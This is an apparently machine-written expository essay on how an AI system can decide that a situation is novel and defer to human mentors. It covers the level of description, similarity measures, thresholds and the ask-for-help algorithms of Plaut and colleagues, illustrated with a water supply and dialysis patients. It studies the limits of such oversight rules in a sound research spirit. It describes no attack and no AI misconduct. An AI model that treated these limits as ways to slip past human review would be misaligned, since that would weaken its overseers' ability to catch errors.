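# Choosing the Level of Abstraction at Which a Situation Counts as Novel

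## Why deferring in novel situations requires a level of description

An AI system defers when it hands a decision to humans, or asks them what to do, instead of acting on its own judgement. A system that always defers saves its operators no work, but they have no chance to stop a mistake before it happens if it never defers. Researchers in AI safety have proposed a rule between these extremes, under which the system acts alone in familiar situations and defers in novel ones. This rule can't be applied until someone chooses a level of description, because every situation is novel when described in full detail and almost none is when described loosely enough.

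The case for deferring in novel situations starts from errors that nobody can undo. Most learning algorithms improve by trying actions and seeing which ones work, but Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that nobody wants a surgical robot to learn that way. They argue that training in a laboratory, where errors do no harm, does not remove the problem, because a sufficiently general system will eventually meet scenarios that the laboratory lacked. Their remedy is a mentor, a human supervisor whom the system can ask for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), shows why some such help is necessary. Suppose a system faces two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It has no experience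 that distinguishes them, and trying one may leave it with low reward permanently, but a person who already knows which is better can tell it.

This argument gets stronger the longer a system stays in service. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini et al., 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, lists several reasons why a model meets inputs unlike its training data, including that no training set covers every imaginable situation and that the world changes. Such change may be negligible over a few months, but over decades it is probably the main source of novelty. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto et al., 2023) mentions the self-checkout machines that began to appear in supermarkets after the early 2000s, which customers' earlier habits had not prepared them for. A system that runs for fifty years after training will meet technologies, laws and ways of living that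 its trainers could not have considered. Even its concepts may stop fitting the world, which the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong calls model splintering. Deferral lets people alive at the time decide the questions that the trainers never faced.

Plaut and colleagues give a version of the rule that is exact enough to program. The system records each situation in which it asked the mentor and the action the mentor chose. When a new situation arises, a default algorithm proposes an action, and the system measures the distance from the new situation to the nearest recorded one in which the mentor chose that action. If the distance is at most a fixed number ε, the system takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor does, and adds the case to the record.

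An agent can go ahead without asking under an assumption called local generalization, which holds that an action humans chose in one situation is nearly as safe in situations close to it. The assumption uses distances between situations because the exact same state never comes up twice in the real world, so an agent that looked for perfect matches would ask every time.

### A water supply with 400 precedents

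Suppose an AI system has run a city's water supply for decades. When one district runs short, the system lowers the pressure in another to compensate. It has done this 400 times, and the city's engineers approved each reduction, so each is a precedent, a past decision that humans made or approved and that can guide a new one. The system is about to do it again, but this time the district that will lose pressure contains several people on home dialysis, whose machines clean their blood and need a steady flow of mains water. None of the earlier reductions affected such a household, and the system's records have never had a field for home dialysis.

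Whether the 401st reduction is novel depends on which of the following descriptions the system uses.

| Description of the case | Matches among the 400 | What the rule tells the system to do |
|---|---|---|
| Every valve setting, flow reading, household and minute | None | Defer |
| "A routine pressure reduction" | All 400 | Act alone |
| Size of the drop, hour, season, pipe material, outdoor temperature | Perhaps 30 | Act alone |
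| "A pressure reduction in a district with people on home dialysis" | None | Defer |

Describing the situation in full detail makes the system defer here, which is the right result, but only because every situation is novel at that level of detail. The system would also have deferred on all 400 earlier occasions, and an engineer who had approved 400 harmless requests would have little reason to examine the next one closely. "A routine pressure reduction" is also a true description, but a system using it would not defer, and the patients would lose their water.

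The last two rows matter more. The description by drop, hour, season, pipe and temperature is fairly fine, but it leaves out the patients completely. The description that includes them is crude, consisting of a single yes-or-no question about the district. The case is therefore new in the way that matters only if dialysis is among the features compared, and adding other kinds of detail doesn't add dialysis to the comparison.

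### Grain, respects and threshold

The phrase "level of abstraction" covers three choices that people often make together without noticing. Grain is how finely a description tells situations apart. A finer grain sorts the same 400 reductions into more and smaller categories. A category is a set of situations that the description treats as the same. A respect is a feature used to compare situations, such as cost, the number of people affected, or the presence of dialysis machines. The familiarity threshold, ε in the rule above, is the distance from past cases beyond which a situation counts as novel. This threshold requires a similarity measure, which is a rule that assigns a degree of likeness, or a distance, to any two situations.

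Raising the threshold blurs small differences much as a coarser grain would, so adjusting one can partly substitute for adjusting the other. Neither can make up for a respect that the similarity measure leaves out. If the measure omits dialysis, the 401st reduction is exactly as close to its precedents as it would be if everyone in the district were healthy, wherever the threshold is set. A low enough threshold would make the system defer, but it would defer just as readily on harmless cases. The measure must also give dialysis enough weight. If dialysis counted for no more than a degree of outdoor temperature, the case would still be classed as familiar.

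Plaut and colleagues acknowledge how much depends on how situations are encoded. In their example, two spots on X-rays measure 3 mm and 3.1 mm across. Normally the two carry a similar risk of cancer, and a doctor's decision about one is a good guide to the other. But if the risk jumps for any spot over 3 mm, an encoding that treats size as a single number still puts the spots side by side, and local generalization fails. A more nuanced encoding, they say, would represent the spots as dissimilar. Their system doesn't need that encoding, only an oracle, a procedure it can call, that returns the distance to the nearest past case. They think the oracle is easier to build than the full encoding, and it may be, but it would still have to return a large distance between 3 mm and 3.1 mm. It therefore has to reflect the jump in risk somehow, and the mathematics assumes that it does.

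More general treatments have the same gap. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer, 2025) defines novelty using only a space of possible states, a measure of dissimilarity and a history of observations. It notes that one may choose a measure that distinguishes every state or one that ignores changes irrelevant to the task, and that one may add a threshold. The definition works equally well with any of these choices and gives no guidance on which to make.

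### Rarity, surprise, uncertainty and ambiguity

Several other conditions might make a system stop and ask, and engineers sometimes use one of them as a stand-in for novelty. But these conditions don't always coincide with novelty, and the differences matter for deferral.

A situation can be rare without being novel. If the city's main aqueduct has failed twice in forty years, a third failure would be very rare but not novel, since the record holds two precedents. The literature does not draw this distinction consistently. *Novelty is not surprise*, a study of human decision-making, measures novelty by how infrequently a state has occurred, which makes novelty a matter of degree and close to rarity. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) refers to regions with "little or no training data", which covers both rare and novel cases. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*,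 think it is a mistake to treat statistical outliers as novel, because on their account detecting novelty means checking memory for a match, and an outlier may have one.

Surprise needs an expectation, which novelty does not. Barto and his co-authors define it as a discrepancy between what an observer expected and what happened, and observe that something can be unanticipated without being new. If demand for water at three in the morning reaches the level of a weekday breakfast, the system's forecast was wrong, though it has handled that level of demand thousands of times. (Describe the event as "breakfast-level demand at three in the morning" and it may be new as well. This distinction, too, is only as firm as the description.)

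Prijatelj and colleagues use "uncertainty" to mean a lack of complete information. When a gauge breaks and the reservoir could be anywhere between 60 and 70 per cent full, the system is uncertain which level is correct, but all of those levels are familiar. A system can also be confident in a situation that is novel, and this is the dangerous case for a deferral rule. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) reports experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right wall, but in the test the character could come across it in the middle of the level. The researchers had the agent ask an expert for help whenever its probabilities over possible moves showed high uncertainty. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle, which was the real difference from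 training, but it asked repeatedly after it had run on to the wall and found nothing there. Even when the agent seldom asked, it performed better than it did with no help, so uncertainty was still a useful signal, although it came after the mistake. The water system is in a worse position, because 400 approved precedents give it every reason to be confident about the 401st case.

Ambiguity is a property of the data. Suppose a slow leak and a filling rooftop tank produce the same night-time flow reading, and the system has thousands of examples of both. The system cannot tell them apart from that reading, and more examples will not help. Hendrickx and colleagues call refusing to answer for this reason ambiguity rejection. They distinguish it from novelty rejection, in which the input is too different from anything in training. A filter can catch novelty by comparing the input with the training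 data, without using the model's prediction. Catching ambiguity requires a check that uses the model's output, such as its confidence. The CoinRun agent had this kind of check.

They say ambiguity can arise because the chosen features leave out something that determines the answer. In the dialysis case, if the water system never records dialysis and keeps lowering pressure, entries that look identical in its records will sometimes end harmlessly and sometimes in a death. The cases would eventually look ambiguous to the system, so it might start asking, but only after deaths had appeared in its records.

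### Novelty in the world, in observation and in the agent

So far "the situation" has meant both the state of the city and the system's records of it. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) separates the two and adds a third place where novelty can occur, the agent's internal state.

- **World novelty.** Compare the present state of the world with every state met so far, using a dissimilarity function suited to the task. If even the smallest dissimilarity exceeds a threshold, the state is a world novelty. In symbols, w is novel when the minimum of D(w′, w) over all past states w′ is greater than δ.
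- **Observation novelty.** Make the same comparison after passing each state through a "perceptual operator", meaning the sensors and processing that stand between the world and the agent. Differences that the operator drops no longer count.
- **Agent novelty.** The agent's recognition function either cannot match the input to any of its internal states or assigns it to a special state reserved for novel inputs. A wrong match does not count as novelty.

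The first two tests, like the deferral rule, compare the smallest distance from a record with a threshold. Their record contains everything the agent has lived through, whether or not the agent stored it, while the deferral rule's record contains only the cases on which the mentor ruled. Agent novelty depends less directly on the dissimilarity function, because the recognition function has to approximate it from data or from fixed rules, without access to it. Every choice of functions and thresholds gives a different theory of novelty, and Boult and colleagues remark that any task has infinitely many such theories.

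A system can defer only on what it recognizes as new, and something can be new in the world, in the observations or to the agent without being new in all three. A novelty is imperceptible if it exists in the world but produces no observation novelty. It is ignored if it exists in the world or in the observations and the agent does not register it. A "faux" novelty, such as a transmission glitch that makes an old scene look new, would produce needless deferrals. A novelty is a nuisance when its world regret and observation regret differ significantly. Regret is the loss from the action taken compared with the loss from the best one. World regret takes all the facts into account, while observation regret considers only what the agent could perceive.

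The dialysis case gets all three unwelcome labels. The district differs from every earlier one in the world, but the pressure and flow readings don't reflect the difference, so the novelty is imperceptible. The system files the case as routine, so the novelty is also ignored. If the system lowers the pressure and a patient dies, world regret is high, but no agent working from the same readings could have done better, so observation regret is zero and the novelty is a nuisance. If the city gave the system a live register of dialysis patients, the novelty could show up in its observations, and a system that still filed the case as routine would be ignoring something it could perceive. Adding a data source fixes imperceptible novelty, but fixing ignored novelty requires changing how the system recognizes situations.

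Classifying the case as a world novelty with high regret assumes that dialysis matters. The dissimilarity function is relative to a task and may assign zero to states that differ only in ways irrelevant to that task. If the task is to keep reservoirs balanced, the function can treat districts with and without dialysis patients as the same, and then the case is not a world novelty. If the loss measures only litres delivered, there is no regret either. Boult and colleagues warn against fixing in advance what matters to a task, because a novel state may affect it unpredictably, and they concede that only an oracle with full access could say whether a world state is truly novel.

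Novelty still depends on the level of description when it is defined in other ways. Gamage and colleagues report that SAIL-ON, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, defines a novel situation as one that violates an implicit or explicit assumption in the agent's model of the world. The dialysis case qualifies if the system implicitly assumes that "nobody here needs constant pressure to stay alive". It presumably does, but it also makes countless other assumptions, nearly all of them unimportant, and new situations will violate some of those every day.

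A larger dissimilarity also doesn't mean a larger problem. Boult and colleagues tested this on CartPole, a standard control task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They put two versions of the world in the same observed state, applied the action that is best in the first version, and measured how far the results diverged. They chose this measure over geometric distance between states, which changes with the units of measurement. Changing the strength of the push and adding a constant sideways force both increased the dissimilarity. But an agent built for the original world performed just as well across a wide range of push strengths and failed only at the extremes, while the sideways force degraded its performance steadily. Both changes were novel by the same measure, so a system that deferred on both would have wasted its operators' time whenever the change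 in push strength was not extreme.

### The missile that flies 51 km

*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) grants that, philosophically, everything we meet in the real world is novel, and adds that things are novel only in comparison with something else. It gives the example of an AI agent whose model sets the maximum range of missiles at 50 km, and which then meets a missile that flies 51 km. The missile is technically novel if the agent makes no allowance for small variations, but familiar if the agent has a threshold of 2 km.

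They say the extra kilometre most likely makes no difference to the agent, and they suggest calling it a nuisance novelty. This is looser than the definition they cite. Boult and colleagues call a harmless difference, one with minimal effect on regret, a managed novelty, and use "nuisance" for a mismatch between two kinds of regret.

The same paper also shows that range matters a great deal. In its test scenario, an AI agent flies a fighter jet against an ammunition store while evading surface-to-air missiles. When the missiles' range increases, the agent does not recognize the change and keeps sending aircraft to be destroyed. The researchers grade such changes by size, with ranges centred on 50 km for the easy version, 55 km for the medium and 60 km for the hard. But size alone would mislead a designer setting a familiarity threshold. An increase from 50 to 60 km is harmless if the jet's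 route stays 70 km from the launcher, while an increase from 50 to 51 km is enough to bring the jet down if its route passes at 50.5 km. The right threshold depends on where the aircraft flies and how serious its loss would be, which the range figures don't include.

Anyone who wants to use the deferral rule needs to know how the level of description, once respects and threshold are fixed, affects the number of decisions that reach humans and the amount of harm that gets past them. They also need a reason to choose one level over another. The natural answer is that a good description includes the features that matter, but according to the circularity argument, a system cannot know which features those are without already relying on the values that deferral exists to protect.

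## How the grain determines the number of deferrals and the safety they provide

In the simplest form of the deferral rule, a system defers the first time it meets a case in a new category, keeps the humans' answer as a precedent, and handles later cases in that category without deferring. It therefore defers exactly once per category. To find out how much work a given grain will cause, a designer can sort a log of past decisions into categories at that grain and count the categories.

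### Estimating the burden from a log

The most informative count is the number of categories seen exactly once. I. J. Good and Alan Turing arrived at it while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). Their estimate is a simple ratio:

chance that the next case is novel ≈ (categories seen exactly once) ÷ (number of cases)

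Suppose a system has logged 10,000 decisions, and its designer tries three descriptions on them.

| How the description sorts the log | Categories seen once | Estimated chance that the next case is novel |
|---|---|---|
| Full detail, so that every entry is distinct | 10,000 | 100% |
| Many common categories and some rare ones | 300 | 3% |
| Five broad categories, each seen often | 0 | 0% |

Every row uses the same log, so only the description changes the expected workload, which ranges from deferring every decision to deferring none. At a deferral rate of 3%, a system that makes 1,000 decisions a day would send its operators about 30 on the first day, and fewer later as the rare categories gained precedents.

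To see why the ratio works, suppose that the next case joins the log, making 10,001 cases, and that their order carries no information, so each was equally likely to come last. The last case is novel exactly when it is the only member of its category. The chance of a novel case is therefore the expected share of the 10,001 cases that are the only members of their categories, and the share among the 10,000 already logged is very close to that. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that the bias from using the smaller log falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of cases.

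Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the log's entries was equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy it, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) assumes such draws when it states the estimate. A water company's log violates exchangeability if burst pipes cluster in winter, or if a new technology introduces cases that could not have occurred in the log's first years.

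When the assumption holds, the estimate is fairly accurate in absolute terms. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* puts its worst-case mean squared error at between 0.608/n and 0.618/n for n cases. With 10,000 cases, the typical error is about 0.8 of a percentage point, so an estimate of 3% is informative. An estimate of 0% is much less informative if the danger is rare, because a sixth category that comes up once in 10,000 cases on average has a 37% chance of being absent from the whole log. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) warns against assigning zero probability to what a sample lacks, and cites a proof that no estimator is consistent for every distribution. A designer can't tell by counting categories whether a risk is one in 10,000 or one in a million.

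The estimate also concerns only workload. Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 decisions, scattered at random, were pressure reductions that would have cut off a patient on home dialysis. With the fully detailed description, engineers see all 20, mixed in with 9,980 requests that needed no attention. With the five broad categories, they see only five cases and the system handles the rest on its own, so there is about a 1% chance that they see even one of the 20.

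If the designer now splits each broad category in two by pipe material, the engineers see ten cases, probably still with no dialysis patient among them. If the designer splits by whether the district has a dialysis patient, the engineers again see at most ten cases, but these include the first dialysis case in each broad category, and their decision on that case becomes the precedent for the category's other dialysis cases. Only the split by dialysis protects anyone, although the two splits are equally fine-grained and produce about the same number of deferrals. If no category has exactly one member, the Good–Turing estimate is also zero for both.

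### How fast new categories keep arriving

A system that will serve for decades needs a forecast for its next million cases, and a log of 10,000 is too small to support one. The Good–Toulmin estimator, which *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes, predicts how many new categories will appear in a further batch of cases. If the batch is as large as the log, the estimator takes the number of categories seen once, subtracts the number seen twice, adds the number seen three times, and so on. It performs well for batches up to the size of the log but can become unstable for larger ones, because it multiplies the number of categories seen k times by the kth power of the ratio of batch size to log size. For a batch 100 times the size of the log, it multiplies the number of categories seen three times by a million.

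Longer forecasts need a model of how categories arise, and one of the simplest is an urn. The urn holds a black ball of weight a and, for each past case, a ball of weight 1 in the colour of that case's category. Each new case is generated by drawing a ball with probability proportional to its weight. A coloured ball puts the case in an existing category, and the black ball opens a new one. Case n + 1 therefore opens a new category with probability a/(a + n), and the expected number of categories after n cases is roughly a × ln(1 + n/a).

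With a = 50, this gives about 265 categories after 10,000 cases and about 495 after a million, so the system defers about 265 times in its first 10,000 decisions and only about 230 times in the next 990,000. After a million cases, the chance that the next one is novel is about one in 20,000. A larger a can represent a finer grain, since a finer description opens new categories more often. With a = 5,000, the system would defer on about 5,500 of its first 10,000 cases, which few operators would tolerate, but on only about 21,000 of the next 990,000. So in this model, deferrals eventually become rare enough to tolerate even with a fine grain.

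That conclusion depends on new categories becoming rare as quickly as they do in the urn. The Pitman–Yor model adds a discount d between 0 and 1. After n cases in k categories, the next case opens a new category with probability (a + dk)/(a + n), so each category that appears makes further new ones a little more likely. When d is 0, the model is the same as the urn. When d is positive, the number of categories eventually grows in proportion to n raised to the power d. With d = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in cases produces roughly ten times as many categories.

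We can compare the two using a Pitman–Yor model with d = 0.5 and a = 0, in which the first case opens the first category.

| | Urn, a = 50 | Pitman–Yor, d = 0.5, a = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Categories after 10,000 cases | 265 | 113 |
| Chance that the next case is novel | 0.50% | 0.56% |
| Categories after a million cases | 495 | 1,128 |
| Chance that the next case is novel | 0.005% | 0.056% |

After 10,000 cases the two systems defer at nearly the same rate, but over the next 990,000 cases one defers about 230 times and the other about 1,000 times. A designer who knew to check the total number of categories in the log could tell them apart more easily at 10,000 cases than an operator who watched only the deferral rate.

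Both models assume exchangeability. They allow new categories to become rarer at different speeds, but not to become more common because the world has changed. If that assumption holds, which model fits depends on the world and on the description the designer chooses. Sorting pressure reductions by season and pipe material will soon stop producing new categories, whereas sorting them by the customers affected will keep producing new ones for as long as people move house.

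### The rule with distances

Many features that matter to a decision vary gradually, without the sharp boundaries that categories impose. Plaut and colleagues therefore use distances, and count a situation as familiar if it is close enough to a suitable precedent. Their default algorithm, which proposes the actions, also has to learn, and the complete procedure in their 2025 paper combines this learning with the test for familiarity. The version for two possible actions runs as follows.

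1. The system starts with a finite list of candidate policies and gives them all equal weight. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.
2. When a state arrives, the system draws an action at random, with probabilities set by the weighted votes of the policies.
3. The familiarity test then decides whether the system takes that action or asks the mentor. The test uses only past states in which the mentor chose the same action.
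4. Whatever the result of the test, with a small fixed probability the system asks the mentor for the purpose of learning, and lowers the weight of every policy that would have chosen differently.

The restriction to the same action in step 3 makes the rule stricter than an ordinary test for novelty. A state can be very close to a precedent and still trigger a question if the mentor chose a different action there. The random checks in step 4 improve the default policy for the future, but they don't prevent a mistake in the current state, because in a familiar state the system takes its own proposed action even when a check is due.

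The rule limits harm only if local generalization holds, and the authors state that assumption as a formula. Let s be the present state and s′ a past one, and write π(s) for the action the mentor would choose in s. Let μ(s, a) be the probability that taking action a in state s avoids catastrophe, by which the authors mean any irreparable harm. They call this probability the payoff. The assumption is that for some constant L and all pairs of states,

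|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × ‖s − s′‖

The left-hand side is what the system loses by copying the mentor's action from s′ instead of asking about s. The right-hand side is the distance between the two states multiplied by L, which limits how quickly that loss can grow with distance. If L is 0.5 and the states are 0.01 apart, copying adds at most half a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe.

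The system only copies across distances of ε or less, so each mistake, meaning an action that differs from the mentor's, adds at most Lε to the risk. If the default policy makes R mistakes, the total added risk is at most LεR. A smaller ε therefore makes the system safer, but each precedent then covers a smaller region. In n dimensions, the number of precedents needed to cover the whole space grows in proportion to (1/ε)ⁿ. Halving ε halves the maximum risk added per mistake, but multiplies the number of precedents by 4 in two dimensions and by 1,024 in ten.

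### A million decisions

Plaut and colleagues balance these effects by setting ε to T^(−1/(n+1)), where T is the number of decisions the system will make. Then the number of questions is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the added risk is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), multiplied by L and by a term that grows with the logarithm of T. The table gives these values for a million decisions, with every unstated constant set to 1.

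| Dimensions | Threshold ε | Questions in total | Questions due to unfamiliar states | Leading factor in the added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 178,000 | 32,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 534,000 | 285,000 | 0.53 |

Each respect in which the system compares situations adds a dimension. Going from two respects to three adds 78,000 deferrals. With ten respects, the system defers on more than half of its decisions, and its threshold is so loose that it applies advice to situations 28 times as far from the original as it does with two. A designer who includes every feature that might matter therefore increases the workload and makes the system less safe.

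The share of decisions that the system asks about falls over time, as Plaut and colleagues set out to prove, but they concede that it barely falls when there are many dimensions. With two dimensions, over a million decisions, the system asks about one in ten. With ten dimensions, it would need 10²² decisions to reach the same rate. Questions accumulate as new categories would in a Pitman–Yor model with a discount of 5/6 in two dimensions and 21/22 in ten. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial stock of past decisions could greatly reduce the number of questions, because the system would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

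In the two-dimensional case, most of the questions are random checks that train the default policy, and only about a tenth come from unfamiliar states. The bound on risk is too weak to certify a system at this scale. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so even in two dimensions the bound on the added risk is about 1.4, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The theorem shows that the added risk shrinks towards zero as T grows, but not that it is small after a million decisions.

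The threshold also depends on how long the system is meant to run. A system planned for a billion decisions in two dimensions would use a threshold of 0.001 instead of 0.01, because it has more chances to make a mistake, so each mistake must do less harm. The kind of decision alone therefore doesn't determine the correct grain, even when everyone agrees on how to measure similarity.

An earlier version of the algorithm shows the same trade-off at a different setting. The bounds that Plaut and colleagues proved in 2024 use a finer threshold, about 0.004 for a million decisions in two dimensions. The leading factor in the added risk is lower, at 0.06, but the number of questions is about 250,000. The mathematics doesn't determine which setting is right, so someone has to decide how many of an engineer's hours a given reduction in risk is worth.

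These figures all measure risk relative to the mentor. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe, a system that performs nearly as well as the mentor may cause one too. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better to abandon the application.

### When a few questions are not enough

Local generalization alone does not make a low rate of asking safe. The 2024 paper proves that, in general, if an algorithm's number of questions grows more slowly than its number of decisions, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even though its mentor never would. This holds when the situations are random points between 0 and 1, local generalization is true, and the algorithm knows L and the full list of situations in advance.

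The proof divides the line into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous. The danger is greatest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization. An answer in one section therefore can't be used to infer which action is safe in the neighbouring sections.

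Small dangers can add up. For example, with a million decisions, 1,000 questions, 31,600 sections and L equal to 1, the system can ask in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 97% or so, and about half of its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess adds, on average, less than one chance in 100,000 of catastrophe, but around 484,000 of them together reduce the system's chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 2%, compared with 100% for the mentor.

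The positive results escape this by adding another assumption, that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn. One standard measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every possible assignment of two actions. A mentor whose correct action can switch independently in tens of thousands of sections belongs to a class with an enormous VC dimension. For simpler mentors, the default policy soon stops making many mistakes, and the threshold limits the cost of those that remain. (If the VC dimension is the measure, the situations must also not be too concentrated in one place. A stricter measure of simplicity removes that condition.)

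Simplicity without local generalization also fails. Plaut and colleagues prove this with a mentor who takes one action inside one short section of the line and the other action everywhere else, which is about as simple as a policy can be. Any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal. With the numbers above, a system that asks 1,000 questions has about a 3% chance of finding the special section, while about 32 of a million random situations will fall in it. A system that hasn't found the section can't know when to behave differently, so it is nearly certain to make a fatal mistake.

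The dialysis patients fall in a section like this if the similarity measure leaves out dialysis. The engineers follow a simple policy of approving pressure reductions except where someone's life depends on the flow. But the exceptions are scattered among cases that look identical to the system, and the answer changes abruptly when the system reaches one.

### What the distance has to reflect

Local generalization compares distances with payoffs, and payoffs are probabilities of avoiding catastrophe. So whether a distance satisfies the assumption depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Moving L to the other side of the inequality makes this plain:

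‖s − s′‖ ≥ (safety lost by copying the mentor's action from s′) ÷ L

L times the distance between two situations must be at least as large as the drop in the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the decision from one is copied to the other. Suppose a doctor leaves a 3 mm spot on an X-ray alone and removes a 3.1 mm spot. For the larger spot, removal avoids catastrophe with probability 0.99 and leaving it alone with probability 0.70, so copying the decision about the smaller spot loses 0.29. If distance is the difference in millimetres, L must be at least 2.9. If the larger spot measured 3.01 mm and carried the same risk, L would have to be at least 29, and at 3.001 mm at least 290. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, no value of L is large enough.

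The remedy is to add a coordinate that is 0 for spots up to 3 mm and 1 for larger ones. The two spots are then about 1 apart, and an L of 0.29 is enough. But whoever adds the coordinate has to know that the risk jumps at 3 mm, which is a fact about harm as much as about measurement.

Choosing the units of distance is also a way of choosing the grain. If a designer divides every distance by ten and leaves the threshold formula alone, the same inequality holds only with an L ten times as large, so the cap on added risk is ten times as high. The space is also a tenth as wide, so in n dimensions the system needs 10ⁿ times fewer precedents to cover it. The system can run without a value for L, but that value determines whether its guarantee is useful.

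The assumption is also one-sided. It rules out a small distance between situations where copying would be dangerous, but not a large distance between situations where copying would be safe. The second kind of error leads only to unnecessary questions, though there can be a great many of them. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measures this in a mathematical test. A system learned a function from examples in one region and then faced queries far outside it. The formula it inferred was periodic, meaning that its values repeat at regular intervals. This settled the answer for 56.3% of the distant queries, and on those the formula was essentially exact. A detector based on the nearest training example declined every distant query, so more than half of its refusals were unnecessary.

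This suggests a system that models how its domain works could defer far less often than one that only measures distance. But the training examples covered only 61% of one period, so they never showed the function repeating. The repetition came from the form of the inferred formula, and if that formula had been wrong, the system would have answered wrongly in the places where the distance detector declined to answer.

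A designer can always satisfy the local generalization assumption by making the grain as fine as possible. If any two different situations are 1 apart and L is 1, the inequality holds whatever counts as a catastrophe, because probabilities never differ by more than 1. With any threshold below 1, however, the system then asks about everything it hasn't seen in exactly the same form. A measure that puts all situations at distance zero satisfies the assumption only if every action the mentor ever takes is equally safe everywhere. The useful measures lie between these extremes, where the inequality can fail.

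### The reply that the system needs only a distance

Plaut and colleagues argue that this doesn't demand too much knowledge, because the system needs only the distance to the nearest relevant precedent. They say a suitable encoding has to exist, but the system doesn't have to know which one it is. Engineers already have many methods for scoring how far an input lies from past data, and such a score could be used as the distance.

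The system learns only from the mentor's answers and never observes payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on what the payoffs are. The 2025 paper concludes that a single run satisfies the bounds for every payoff function that obeys local generalization. The guarantee holds even if someone picks the worst of these functions after the system has made all its decisions. If dry taps, burst mains and contaminated water all vary smoothly with the chosen distance, the system is protected against each of them without being told that any of them is bad.

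This method removes part of the need to decide in advance what matters, because the system needs no ranking of harms and no figure for how bad each one is. But the safety guarantee covers only the payoff functions that obey local generalization under the distance in use. A distance that leaves out dialysis excludes every payoff function on which dialysis patients matter, unless the features it does include happen to reveal where those patients live. In that case the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to the harm the city cares about, and no one could tell this from the system's behaviour, since the system never observes payoffs.

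A suitable encoding nearly always exists, because a designer with complete knowledge could place every situation according to the right action and how bad a mistake would be. But its existence isn't enough. The reply doesn't include a way for a builder to tell whether a detector returns the distances this encoding would give. Checking the detector against the mentor's past answers would catch some failures, but not those in regions where nobody has asked the mentor.

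A cautious designer could include many respects, so that the guarantee covers every harm that varies smoothly with any of them. This reduces dependence on any particular view of what matters, and may be sensible for a handful of respects. But by the earlier figures, ten respects already lead to more than half a million questions in a million decisions. The designer could instead learn the similarity measure from people or weaken the assumption.

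Plaut and colleagues list the need for perfect distances as a limitation of their work. They compare it to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem. Detectors in use take their distances from whatever representation is available. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a detector for robots that learn by imitation, which uses the robot policy's internal encoding of what the robot observes. The detector has two neural networks. One has fixed random settings, and the other is trained to reproduce the first one's outputs on observations from a few successful runs. When the second network's outputs stop matching, the observation is probably unlike those runs.

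The detector is meant to detect only differences that are likely to hurt the policy's performance, so it does favor some kinds of difference over others. The task on which the robot trained determines which kinds. That is reasonable for predicting whether a robot will drop a cup, but it gives no assurance about harms that never affected success at the task, such as injury to a bystander in a kitchen when no bystanders were present during training.

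### Work that changes the assumption

Later theoretical work has tended to keep local generalization and change other parts of the model. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor. Its system can either act or abstain, and abstaining is always safe. The system starts from a situation in which acting is known to be beneficial and measures unfamiliarity by distance from it. Beyond a certain radius, it always abstains. Within that radius, it divides the space into small boxes and acts in each one until the results show that acting there is harmful.

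This design still assumes that payoffs change at a limited rate with distance. The version with a mentor can run without knowing the constant L, but this one uses L to decide when a box is bad enough to abandon. It also has to make some mistakes to learn, since abstaining produces no information, and it relies on the radius to keep those mistakes from being catastrophic. Liaw and Plaut leave relaxing the smoothness assumption to future work.

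Another approach doesn't use distance. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an idealized agent that considers every computable model of its environment and gives simpler models more weight. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it believe that a very large penalty is possible. As good rewards accumulate, the agent becomes confident that familiar behaviour won't trigger the penalty.

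When an event happens for the first time, many models that fit the agent's entire past predict that the penalty begins with that event. If the event has a short description, some of these models are simple and therefore have substantial weight, so the agent's expected reward drops sharply. A mentor takes over once the expected reward falls below a fixed level. On this account, a moment is more novel the shorter the program needed to distinguish it from everything before it, so a moment that only a long list of particulars can distinguish from the past is hardly novel.

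This avoids the problem that every situation is unique in full detail, because uniqueness alone no longer triggers deferral. It also guarantees that the agent will never cause an event before a mentor has done so, provided the penalty is at least 2^(K+C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event and C is a constant. The agent may start causing the event alone after enough earlier occurrences, and a larger penalty raises the number of occurrences needed.

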